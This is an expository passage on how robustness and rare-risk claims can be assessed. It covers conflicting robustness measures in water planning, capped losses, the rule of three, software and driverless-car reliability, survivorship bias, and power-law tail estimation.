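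The first problem was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 scenarios. The second was the operation of Lake Como in Italy, where managers must keep the lake low to prevent floods but high to irrigate farms, with 19 operating policies and 28 climate scenarios. The third was flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on a Dutch one, with 11 plans and 3,000 scenarios. For every pair of robustness measures, McPhail and colleagues calculated how often the two ranked a pair of plans in the same order. Agreement ranged from 6 to 100 percent. The table gives some of their results.

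| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas flood damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average performance | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and shortfall below the plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

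The worst-case figures for Adelaide are low for the same reason as those for the war in the invented example. Many of the 72 plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, meaning supply fell short of demand every year. The worst-case rule therefore ranked those plans as equal, although they still differed on other measures.

Two measures of robustness, applied to the same 19 policies and 28 scenarios for Lake Como, agreed on 97 percent of comparisons for flooding but 6 percent for irrigation. One is a policy's largest regret. The other adds up how far a policy falls below its own median in the worse half of futures, so consistent policies score well on it. McPhail and colleagues attribute the difference to snowmelt. Climate projections for the Alps agree that less of it will reach the lake in summer but differ on the timing, which hurts irrigation supply much more unevenly under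 some policies than others. Two members of the team, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti, had already compared five classic decision rules on the lake. They found that analysts can underestimate how well the system will perform if they choose a rule that does not match the decision maker's attitude to risk.

These figures do not show that half of all robustness rankings are arbitrary. The comparison included only plans that optimization had already selected, so it left out plainly inferior plans, on which most measures would have agreed. Agreement about pairs of plans also does not show whether two measures would choose the same best plan, which is what a water board needs to know.

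In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) tested different ways of generating plans, sampling futures, measuring robustness and identifying the important uncertainties for the Research Triangle in North Carolina. They found that these choices led to substantially different plans. The robustness measures they compared were two based on regret and two based on thresholds. According to Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, the plan that was most robust by a regret measure was among the least robust by a threshold measure.

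*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, a set of slides by Reed and Herman (2016), reports that the utilities wanted reliability above 99 percent, drought restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent of revenue. Of the four measures, only the one that checked all these requirements together led to a plan that met them. This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters, though the comparison favours the threshold approach almost by construction, because the utilities had stated their requirements as thresholds. Reed and Herman also found that growth in demand affected success more than river flows did. An assessment that varied only the climate would have missed this larger influence, whichever measure it used.

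Bonham and colleagues built a tool that lets people compare policies for Lake Mead on more than 50 measures. When they selected policies as earlier studies of the river had, using preset requirements and a single type of measure, the chosen policies led to severe shortages that the selection had not revealed. They also describe a workshop in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policies after seeing results for four objectives instead of two. People may not know which measure they care about until they see how much they would have to give up on another.

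Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, used five measures of robustness to design a policy for Europe's shift to sustainable energy. They concluded that analysts should use several measures, because each emphasizes a different aspect of robustness. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, warn of "overfitting to robustness criteria", in which a decision optimized for one criterion does badly by another that is just as reasonable. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider decisions based on predictions without reliable error bounds, which machine learning often produces. For these decisions, worst-case methods often give guarantees too weak to be useful, while regret methods can lead to choices more optimistic than those made by trusting the prediction.

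Other results are more reassuring. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret and by their average regret. The two measures give similar results until 2050, then diverge on when emissions should become net negative. Both are regret measures, however, and the paper acknowledges that a different kind of measure might change the rankings more. The EDHEC Climate Institute describes a study in which three quite different rules all recommended increasing emission cuts gradually when the uncertainty concerned economic growth or the cost of cutting emissions. With even a small uncertainty about how fast damage rises with temperature, some rules favoured steeper cuts, so the agreement depended on which uncertainties the analysts included.

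The ranking of strategies may be more stable than their robustness scores. Using a standard model of lake pollution, McPhail, Maier and colleagues found in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* that the choice of scenarios strongly affected how robust each plan appeared but had much less effect on their ranking. That supports the Bureau of Reclamation's decision to compare alternatives instead of estimating each one's chance of success. The finding is less reassuring when the scenarios omit an event like the warehouse fire, which harms one strategy far more than its rivals.

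### Dominance and capped losses

An absolute assessment of robustness would have to hold for every shock that could occur. Dominance is one of two kinds of claim that come close. One strategy *dominates* another if its loss is never larger and is sometimes smaller. If an insurer sells the same policy for 400 dollars on its website and for 500 through an agent, a buyer can tell without listing possible disasters that the 400-dollar policy is better in all of them, including those nobody has imagined.

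McPhail and colleagues write that if one plan always outperforms another, every measure will rank the two in the same order. Apart from possible ties, this holds for the worst-case, regret and threshold rules, but not for measures of consistency, which can favor a strategy with consistently poor results. In the manufacturer's original three states, a strategy that always earned 10 would be steadier than the stockpile but would earn less in every state.

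Dominance still rests on assumptions. The policies must really be identical, so the agent must not, for example, help customers with claims. The choice must also not affect the shocks themselves. A lock changes the chance of theft, so a cyclist can't justify going without one by reasoning that, whether or not a thief comes, they will be richer by the price of the lock. For the same reason, dominance is a poor guide against an enemy who studies the defences before choosing an attack. Even where dominance holds, it is only comparative, and the better of two insurance policies may still leave a family without a home.

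The second kind of claim is a cap on losses, such as the gambler's ten dollars. Someone who pays 300 dollars for an option, a contract that gives the right but not the duty to buy shares at a fixed price, can lose at most 300 dollars on it, because the holder can let the option lapse whatever happens to the shares. Here *L(s, x)* ≤ 300 for every *x*, and showing this requires no list of shocks. This is the best counterexample to the claim that all assessments are conditional, and it needs a more careful answer than pointing out that the holder could also be burgled.

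Whether a cap on losses is reliable depends first on whether the contract sets it or someone merely expects the loss to stop there. On April 20, 2020, with storage nearly full, an American crude oil contract that was about to expire closed at minus 37.63 dollars a barrel, though many people had assumed that the price of oil could not fall below zero. Someone who had bought at 10 dollars, expecting to lose 10 at most, lost 47.63. An option buyer's cap is sounder because the contract gives the buyer the right to walk away, and it would fail only if a court or the other party did not honour that right.

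A cap also applies only to the losses included in *L*, and to one person's share of them. Limited liability means that shareholders cannot lose more than they put into a company, but if the company collapses owing millions, its creditors bear the rest. The option buyer's 300-dollar cap does not include the further harm to the buyer if the shares were meant to pay for a child's education. Some strategies are also meant to prevent harm that no contract can cap. A city can limit what it spends on a flood barrier, but this does not limit the damage a flood could do.

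A good cap on losses replaces an endless list of possible shocks with a few assumptions about a single mechanism, which a lawyer or an engineer can check. Those assumptions can be so secure that it sounds pedantic to call the protection conditional. But the cap protects only a defined sum, and people who ask whether a bank, a city or a household is robust are usually asking about much more than that sum.

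### No free lunch

Some writers look to mathematics for a general proof that no strategy can be good against everything. The best-known candidate is David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It deals with search methods, which look for the best value of some quantity by trying one possibility after another. Under the theorems, any two methods that never try the same possibility twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

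Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes. One searcher always opens the left and middle boxes. Another opens the left box first, then the middle one if the left held a prize and the right one if it did not. Both find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, as would any other searcher. If all arrangements count equally, the contents of one box give no information about the others, so they can't help a searcher choose which box to open next. A method that does better than another on some arrangements must do worse on others.

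The no-free-lunch theorems support the relational view of robustness in one respect. A method that outperforms its rivals does so because its assumptions fit the problems it meets, and Wolpert and Macready urged people to build what they know about a problem into the method. Someone who calls a method robust without naming the problems has left out what determines whether the claim is true.

The no free lunch theorems have limited reach because they average over all possible problems equally. Most of those problems have no pattern, as if the height of the ground at each step were independent of its height a metre away. On real ground, and in most real problems, nearby points have similar values, and a method that exploits this will beat blind search. Later mathematicians proved that all methods perform equally well on average only over collections of problems that stay the same however the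 possibilities are shuffled, and very few collections do. Giving every conceivable problem the same weight is itself a strong and badly supported assumption about the world.

Methods with equal average performance can still carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method may beat another by a wide margin on some problems and never lose by a comparable margin, with the averages kept equal by many narrow losses. A cautious person would have good reason to prefer the first method. The theorems also do not extend to strategies like the manufacturer's. If one way of buying parts earns less than another in every state, its average is lower too. The theorems therefore do not prove that no strategy is robust, or that all strategies are equally robust.

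### Robust yet fragile

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies self-correcting systems, describes a trade-off that limits real machines. A person adjusting a shower tap can correct slow drifts in temperature, but when the temperature flickers quickly, the correction arrives after the change has reversed and makes matters worse. Feedback in a machine has the same problem, and in 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a formula for the limit on how far any design can avoid it.

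Let *S(ω)* be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance of frequency *ω*. A value of 0.5 means that the machine halves the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. For a system that is stable without feedback, and whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies, Bode's integral is

∫ ln |*S(ω)*| *dω* = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

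The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it magnifies them, and the two must balance. If a controller halves disturbances across a band 2 units wide, that band contributes 2 × ln 0.5, or about −1.39, to the total. Other frequencies must then contribute +1.39, for instance if the controller doubles disturbances across another band 2 units wide, or magnifies them by about 15 percent across a band 10 units wide. For a system that would run away without control, such as a rocket balanced on its exhaust, the total must be greater than zero, so magnification must outweigh reduction.

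The result is exact, but it applies only to systems that are linear, meaning that doubling the disturbance doubles the response, and whose properties don't change over time. The balance also may not matter in practice, because an engineer who knows that gusts of a certain frequency hardly ever occur can put the magnification there. This does little harm until the gusts change.

In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002), the physician and biologist Marie Csete and the control theorist John Doyle extended the idea to complex systems in general, calling organisms and advanced machines "robust, yet fragile". They argued that such systems can handle the disturbances they evolved or were designed for, but that this robustness makes them extremely sensitive to certain others. The Boeing 777, one of their examples, has computers that keep it steady through turbulence that would tax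 a human pilot, but it depends on those computers working.

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson had already shown in 1999 how such fragility can arise, using a simplified model of a forest where sparks land more often in some places than in others. A planner who wants as much timber as possible cuts firebreaks mainly where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands of trees where they are rare. The forest yields far more timber than one planted at random, and common fires stay small, but a spark in one of the large stands can start an enormous fire. The forest is fragile because the planner optimized it for an assumed pattern of shocks. A planner who is less sure of the pattern can spread the firebreaks more evenly and accept less timber.

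The manufacturer's stockpile fits this description, since the parts that protect the manufacturer from a supplier's failure are the ones the fire destroys. Csete and Doyle found this "robust yet fragile" pattern in many systems, but no theorem shows that it holds for all of them. A badly designed system can often become more robust to several shocks at once. A new weakness may also be tiny compared with the benefit. Seat belts, for example, save many lives and occasionally trap someone in a burning or sinking car. An assessor who learns that a protection creates a new danger still has to find out how large the danger is and how often it will arise.

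## What a record of survival can show

The second premise of the argument is that having survived the past does not rule out a fatal shock in the future. People often judge how likely a danger is by counting how often it has occurred, and they tend to feel safe when the count is zero. Dams, banks and business models get a reputation for robustness largely by lasting. Philosophers have a general reason to accept the premise, which applies to every inference from past to future. The statistical reason is more useful because statisticians can calculate how much risk a clean record of a given length does rule out.

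### The turkey

Taleb's turkey example derives from a chicken in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds the chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarked that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) describes a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Its "statistical department" grows more confident each day that people care about its welfare, until the turkey is killed on day 1,001.

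The turkey reasons like this.

1. The farmer has fed me on each of the past 1,000 days.
2. Tomorrow will resemble those days in the respects that matter.
3. Therefore the farmer will feed me tomorrow.

The conclusion follows from the premises and the first premise is true, so the argument is sound only if the second is true as well. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can establish a premise of that kind. Logic does not guarantee it. The turkey cannot defend it by saying that each new day has so far resembled the ones before, because that supports the premise only if the pattern will continue, which is the point in dispute.

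Assigning probabilities does not help the turkey either. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that the farmer keeps turkeys as pets and that the farmer fattens them for 1,000 days and then kills them. Both predict a meal on each of the first 1,000 days, so the meals are not evidence for one over the other. If the turkey initially thought the pet hypothesis was ten times as likely, it should still think so on the evening of day 1,000.

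The statistical department gets a more optimistic answer because it assumes that the chance of a meal is unknown but the same every day. If it starts by treating all values of that chance as equally likely, the probability of another meal after *n* meals in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace. After 1,000 days that is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent. The probability rises with every meal, so it is highest on the night before the turkey dies.

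Taleb and Pilpel (2004), in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, describe a circular problem. People need a probability distribution to judge whether they have enough data, but they have only the data from which to work out the distribution. They conclude that no amount of information about a market's past lets anyone give a meaningful probability to a catastrophe. They exempt dice, because everyone knows that a die has six faces that don't change. A fair way to judge records of survival is therefore to start with the most favourable case, in which the danger behaves like a die, and then see how far real dangers differ from it.

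### The rule of three

Let there be *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of disaster, and let no disaster have happened. The trials might be years, flights or miles. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

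*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a town has gone a century without a disastrous flood, the 95 percent upper bound on its annual risk is about 3 percent, or one flood every 33 years on average. If floods came that often, about one century in twenty would still pass without any.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true risk may be far lower. The method, applied to many towns, would set the bound too low for at most one in twenty of them. This does not mean that this town's risk has a 95 percent chance of being below 3 percent. A century without a flood is still evidence against frequent floods. If each year had a one in ten chance of a flood, only about one century in 38,000 would pass without one.

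The rule is least useful for rare disasters. The house from the first section had gone fifty years without a disaster, which puts an upper bound of about 6 percent on the annual risk. The two risks its owner needed to tell apart, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, are both far below that bound, so the record does little to distinguish them. Taleb similarly writes that establishing the frequency of an event that happens every 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days of data, and that an event that happens every 5,000 days needs 15,000 or more.

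The rule also requires independent trials. If a hundred banks have each survived ten years and their failures are independent, the record contains a thousand trials and the bound is 0.3 percent a year. But if the danger is a crisis that would strike all the banks together, the record contains only ten trials. The exact bound is then about 26 percent a year, slightly less than 3/*n* because there are so few trials.

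### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers meet this problem in its hardest form when a computer controls something that can kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to go on working. Suppose it has run for *t₀* hours, and that before the test the observer treated every failure rate as equally likely. After the clean run, a rate *λ* has the weight *t₀*e^(−*λt₀*), and a program with that rate has a chance e^(−*λt*) of surviving another *t* hours. Averaging over all rates gives

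*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. In general, a system that has never failed has an even chance of lasting as long again.

Someone with good reason to trust the program can start from a more favourable assumption and get a more favourable answer. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but they show how heavily the answer then depends on the starting assumption. If testers have time for only 1,000 hours of testing and want to conclude that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing, they essentially have to believe that before the test begins.

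Civil aviation usually requires critical equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is reasonable for a fleet, though it sounds excessive for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

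In the same year two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to show such reliability. At the required rate, one computer would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before failing once, and a single failure is very weak evidence of a rate. To satisfy the rule of three, it would have to run for three billion hours without failing. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. For a standard ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years.

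Programmers can also fix the faults that testing uncovers, measure the improvement and project it forward, but the gains shrink. Common faults show up early, while the remaining rare ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for an experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the standard, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

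These limits vary with the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, could pass their stricter standard in about sixteen months. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs every second, so testers cannot run through its inputs far faster than real use would. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that any one numerical limit applies to all systems, and write that cheap computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is accurate and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong is itself correct.

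Regulators have had to make decisions without being able to verify a system's reliability. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, as admitting that it could not establish what it needed to know about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". The A320 became one of the world's most widely flown airliners, so the authority may well have judged correctly, but it could not have shown this beforehand by testing. Very reliable products exist, as Littlewood and Strigini say, and people know which ones they are because so many copies have been in use for so long.

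### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would have to travel 8.8 billion miles and be involved in about 96 deaths. Google's fleet had then covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

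Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company counted 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet must have passed 275 million early in July. It accumulated those miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived after the decision to deploy the cars, as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

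The mileage alone does not meet their test, which requires that nobody die. Waymo's published comparison combines crashes that caused death or serious injury. It reports 95 percent fewer of them than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. That is strong evidence. A comparison of deaths alone would need far more miles, because deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the whole distance, too few for a precise comparison.

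An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Yet in Waymo's own count of crashes with a reported injury, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90 percent. A record from one city is therefore an unreliable guide to another, even when the cars are the same.

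The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped beforehand. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND reasoning but points out that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Driving software does change, so miles driven by last year's version are evidence that this year's is safe only if the update made nothing worse.

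The record has a bigger gap where Black Swans are concerned. Human drivers mostly crash one at a time and for their own reasons, whereas cars that run the same software share its faults. A bad update or a cyberattack, a danger that Kalra and Paddock mention, could make a whole fleet fail on the same afternoon. For estimating the risk of such an event, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to a few years of observing one fleet, so the rule of three gives only a loose upper bound.

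### Only survivors have records

The record discussed so far belongs to something chosen without regard to how it fared. People usually look at records of things that still exist, and this changes how much a record can show.

If 1,000 trading firms each have a 12 percent chance of ruin every year, about 22 will be left after thirty years. Each survivor can truthfully say that it has never failed, and if it applies the rule of three it will put its annual risk at 10 percent or less, which is too low. The rule is meant to mislead no more than about one firm in twenty, and 22 out of 1,000 is well within that limit. But the firms that failed are no longer there to apply the rule, so it misleads every firm that still can.

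Taleb says that a friend bought a package of subprime mortgage loans on the strength of a similar claim, that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe". He also points out that where losses come as rare catastrophes, the histories of surviving firms make the business look better than it is. The remedy is to count the firms that failed as well. Someone who knows that 1,000 firms started and 22 remain after thirty years can recover the 12 percent annual failure rate almost exactly, because 0.88 multiplied by itself thirty times is about 0.022. Nobody could work out that rate from the survivors' accounts alone, however detailed they were. The turkey likewise knew only its own history, and it would have learned more from the farm's books for the previous year.

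### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied the idea of survivorship bias to human extinction. Nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so the history people can observe may make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. They called this effect the *anthropic shadow*.

For example, suppose 1,000 planets have some form of life, and giant asteroids hit half of them in a given period. Creatures able to study the past appear on all 500 planets that escape, but on only 50 of the 500 that are hit. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9 percent, therefore have an impact in their history, although asteroids hit 50 percent of the original planets.

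Critics, among them the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that this biases ordinary estimates from the record. Their simplest objection is that people should treat their own existence as evidence, because frequent lethal impacts would have made it less likely. The chance that a planet escapes and goes on to have observers is 50 percent if half of all planets are hit, and 99 percent if only one in a hundred is. A clean history therefore favours the lower rate by about two to one, just as it would if nobody's survival had been at stake. The shadow appears only if observers take their existence for granted and ask how many of their own kind have clean histories. That share is 91 percent at the higher rate and 99.9 percent at the lower, so a clean history hardly distinguishes the two.

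The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner should not dismiss this by saying that otherwise nobody would be there to wonder about it, because the misses are good evidence that the marksmen did not mean to hit. The story makes it seem odd to take one's own existence for granted. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots and learned something by surviving, whereas nobody existed beforehand to see whether the Earth would produce observers. If there are enough planets, observers will exist somewhere whether catastrophes are common or rare. The dispute therefore depends on whether "I exist" is evidence, and philosophers have not agreed about that.

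The objection is strongest for dangers that arose after there were people to worry about them. People in 1945 could wonder whether they would live to see a nuclear exchange, and their successors have learned that 81 years passed without one. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of about 3.7 percent on the annual risk, which is too high to be reassuring. For older dangers, researchers can partly avoid the dispute by looking at evidence that a catastrophe on Earth would not have erased, such as the craters on the Moon.

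### Knowing how the thing works

The best reply to this argument is that sensible people seldom rely on a record of survival alone. To judge whether a new bridge is safe, engineers pull samples of its steel apart to find the breaking point, use mechanics to work out how a load passes through the structure, and may park heavy lorries on the bridge before it opens. If it carries 1,000 tonnes without damage, they can be confident that it will carry the 400 tonnes of an ordinary rush hour. In the earlier notation, the loss *L(s, x)* never falls as the load *x* rises, so one good result at a high load also covers every lighter load. An afternoon's test can therefore give better evidence of safety than decades of light traffic.

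Tests of a system's parts can show even more. Suppose two safety devices each fail once in 1,000 uses, and either is enough to prevent an accident. Engineers can measure each rate with some tens of thousands of trials. If the devices fail independently, both will fail once in a million uses, a rate that would take millions of trials of the whole system to measure directly. Littlewood and Strigini note that such calculations have worked well in mechanical and electronic design. They list other sources of confidence, such as debugging a prototype thoroughly, keeping the design simple, and changing as little as possible from a design that already works.

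This reply refutes the idea that someone without a long record knows nothing. It does not contradict the second premise, because none of the confidence comes from mere survival. Understanding farms would also have helped the turkey, which would then have seen a thousand generous meals as a bad sign.

However, causal knowledge also depends on circumstances staying the same. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977 and withstood a collision with a cargo ship in 1980, but ships kept growing. In March 2024 a container ship about ten times as large hit one of the piers, and the bridge collapsed, killing six workers. Changes inside a system can also make its record a poor guide. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 15, 1990. That day a fault from a recent software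 update spread through AT&T's long-distance network and disrupted it for about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed in 180 years.

The other condition is a correct model. Loading the Millennium Bridge with parked lorries would not have revealed its sway, which came from the way people walk. The two safety devices may also fail together without an outside event like the flood that disabled the power plant's cooling systems. Suppose they are computer programs written by separate teams, and 1 percent of inputs are hard. Each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and never on an easy one, so each still fails once in 1,000 uses. But they fail together once in 10,000 uses, instead of the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, reliability improved much less than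 it would have if failures were independent.

Engineers guard against a slightly wrong model by building in extra strength. That works when the danger is too much of something identifiable, such as weight or pressure. Software usually fails because of an unlucky combination of inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini think engineers often cannot define what it would mean to overload it, as they can for a bridge. Financial institutions can be closer to software than to bridges in this respect. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of 1.8 billion dollars, less than 1 percent of its assets. Many banks have absorbed worse, but its frightened depositors withdrew 42 billion dollars the next day.

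## What past data can say about the size of rare shocks

Before the run of March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had never had withdrawals close to that scale. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a shock comes, but not on how large it will be. The argument's third premise is that data on past shocks do not determine how large a future shock can be. This premise faces serious objections, because statisticians have developed methods for estimating extremes that nobody has yet seen.

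### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb calls the domain of thin tails, such as body weight, Mediocristan, and that of fat tails, such as wealth, Extremistan. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, he explains the difference by asking what to expect once a value is already large. A woman in a rich country who reaches 79 can expect to live about 10 more years, and one who reaches 90 can expect about 4.7. Someone who knows only that a person is over 100 can guess 102 or 103 and be nearly right.

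Stock market losses do not approach a limit in this way. In the units Taleb uses, losses worse than 5 average about 8, losses worse than 50 average about 80, and losses worse than 100 average about 250. He thinks wars are similar, so a war known to have killed more than 5 million people would be expected to have killed 10 million or more. A government could therefore correctly predict a war and still not know whether its hospitals and grain stores would cope.

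Taleb gives the example of a derivatives portfolio that depended on British interest rates. Nearly 99 percent of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came on one day, when the European Monetary System collapsed. An analyst who had studied the portfolio up to the day before would have seen almost none of the variation in the full twenty years.

A derivatives portfolio can magnify large moves, so this one may be an extreme case. Taleb's wider evidence comes from forty years of prices and rates. For oil, silver, the S&P 500 share index and several others, he finds that a single day accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy the tails are. Kurtosis is based on fourth powers, so a day with ten times the usual movement counts as much as 10,000 usual days. The finding is good evidence against relying on kurtosis, but weaker evidence about an investor's total losses,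 in which the same day counts only as much as ten usual days.

### The four quadrants

How much a fat tail matters also depends on what the decision maker stands to gain or lose. Taleb calls a payoff simple if it depends only on whether an event happens, and complex if it also depends on how large the event is. Combining these two kinds of payoff with thin and fat tails gives his four quadrants.

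| | Thin tails (Mediocristan) | Fat tails (Extremistan) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple payoff | First quadrant: a bet on a coin toss | Second quadrant: a fixed-sum bet on whether a book will sell a million copies |
| Complex payoff | Third quadrant: the fuel an airliner needs for its passengers' total weight | Fourth quadrant: the losses of an insurer that has promised to pay claims of any size |

Taleb accepts using the best model available in the first three quadrants. In the fourth, he thinks statistical claims are dangerous and people should instead change their exposure, for instance by capping their losses.

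Taleb's map makes clear that his criticism of statistics applies only in some cases, and hardly at all to a casino or a life insurer. But the second quadrant is less safe than it looks. Robustness is itself a yes-or-no question of whether the loss will exceed the largest acceptable loss *c*. An analyst can answer it from past records if *c* lies well within the range of past losses. If *c* is many times larger than any loss on record, the analyst has to extrapolate, and the answer is very uncertain even though the question is simple.

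### Power laws

A *power law* is the simplest model of a fat tail:

P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−α), for *x* ≥ 1.

Here *x* is the size of a shock as a multiple of some starting size, and α is the *tail exponent*. Each time *x* doubles, the probability of exceeding it falls by the same factor, 2^α. With α = 2.5 that factor is about 5.7, whether *x* goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. The *Gaussian* distribution, the familiar bell curve, behaves quite differently. The chance of exceeding its average by 2 standard deviations is about 1 in 44, by 4 it is 1 in 32,000, and by 8 it is less than 1 in a quadrillion. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.)

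Suppose a company has recorded fifty losses above 1 million dollars over ten years and knows that their sizes follow a power law. It wants the probability that such a loss will exceed 100 million. It can estimate α with a method known as the Hill estimator, which uses the fact that the natural logarithm of *x* averages 1/α under a power law. If the fifty logarithms average 0.4, the estimate of α is 2.5. The standard error of the estimate is α/√*k*, where *k* is the number of extreme observations:

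2.5 / √50 ≈ 0.35.

The 95 percent range for α is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, or roughly 1.8 to 3.2. The chance that a loss above 1 million also exceeds 100 million is then:

- 100^(−1.8), or about 1 in 4,000, if α is 1.8
- 100^(−2.5), or 1 in 100,000, if α is 2.5
- 100^(−3.2), or about 1 in 2.5 million, if α is 3.2.

At five recorded losses a year, the company should expect a $100 million loss once in 800 years at one end of the range and once in 500,000 years at the other, which is about 600 times as long. Its data are compatible with both. To narrow that gap to a factor of 2, it would need about 4,200 extreme losses, or around 850 years of records.

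The range also includes α = 2, and a power law with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance. In that case, the variance calculated from the data never settles, because a larger loss eventually arrives and pushes it up again. The company therefore does not know whether the variance, an input to many standard risk formulas, is finite.

All this assumes that the losses follow a power law. IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* warns that the Hill estimator depends strongly on how many of the largest observations the analyst includes, and that it can give a plausible exponent even for data that don't follow a power law. The standard remedy is to estimate the cutoff from the data, test the fit against artificial samples, and compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is Gaussian. With only fifty extremes, several alternatives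 will often fit acceptably, and they can give vastly different probabilities for a loss of 100 million.

Taleb estimated α more than 40,000 times from different samples of economic data and found a typical error of more than 1. He calculated that a smaller change in α can multiply the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten. His figure for the error is probably too high, because he pooled different variables, and some of the scatter must come from real differences between, say, oil prices and exchange rates. But the worked example did not rely on his data. The company in it had the right model and a clean sample, and its answer was still uncertain by a factor of 600.

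### Four hidden generators

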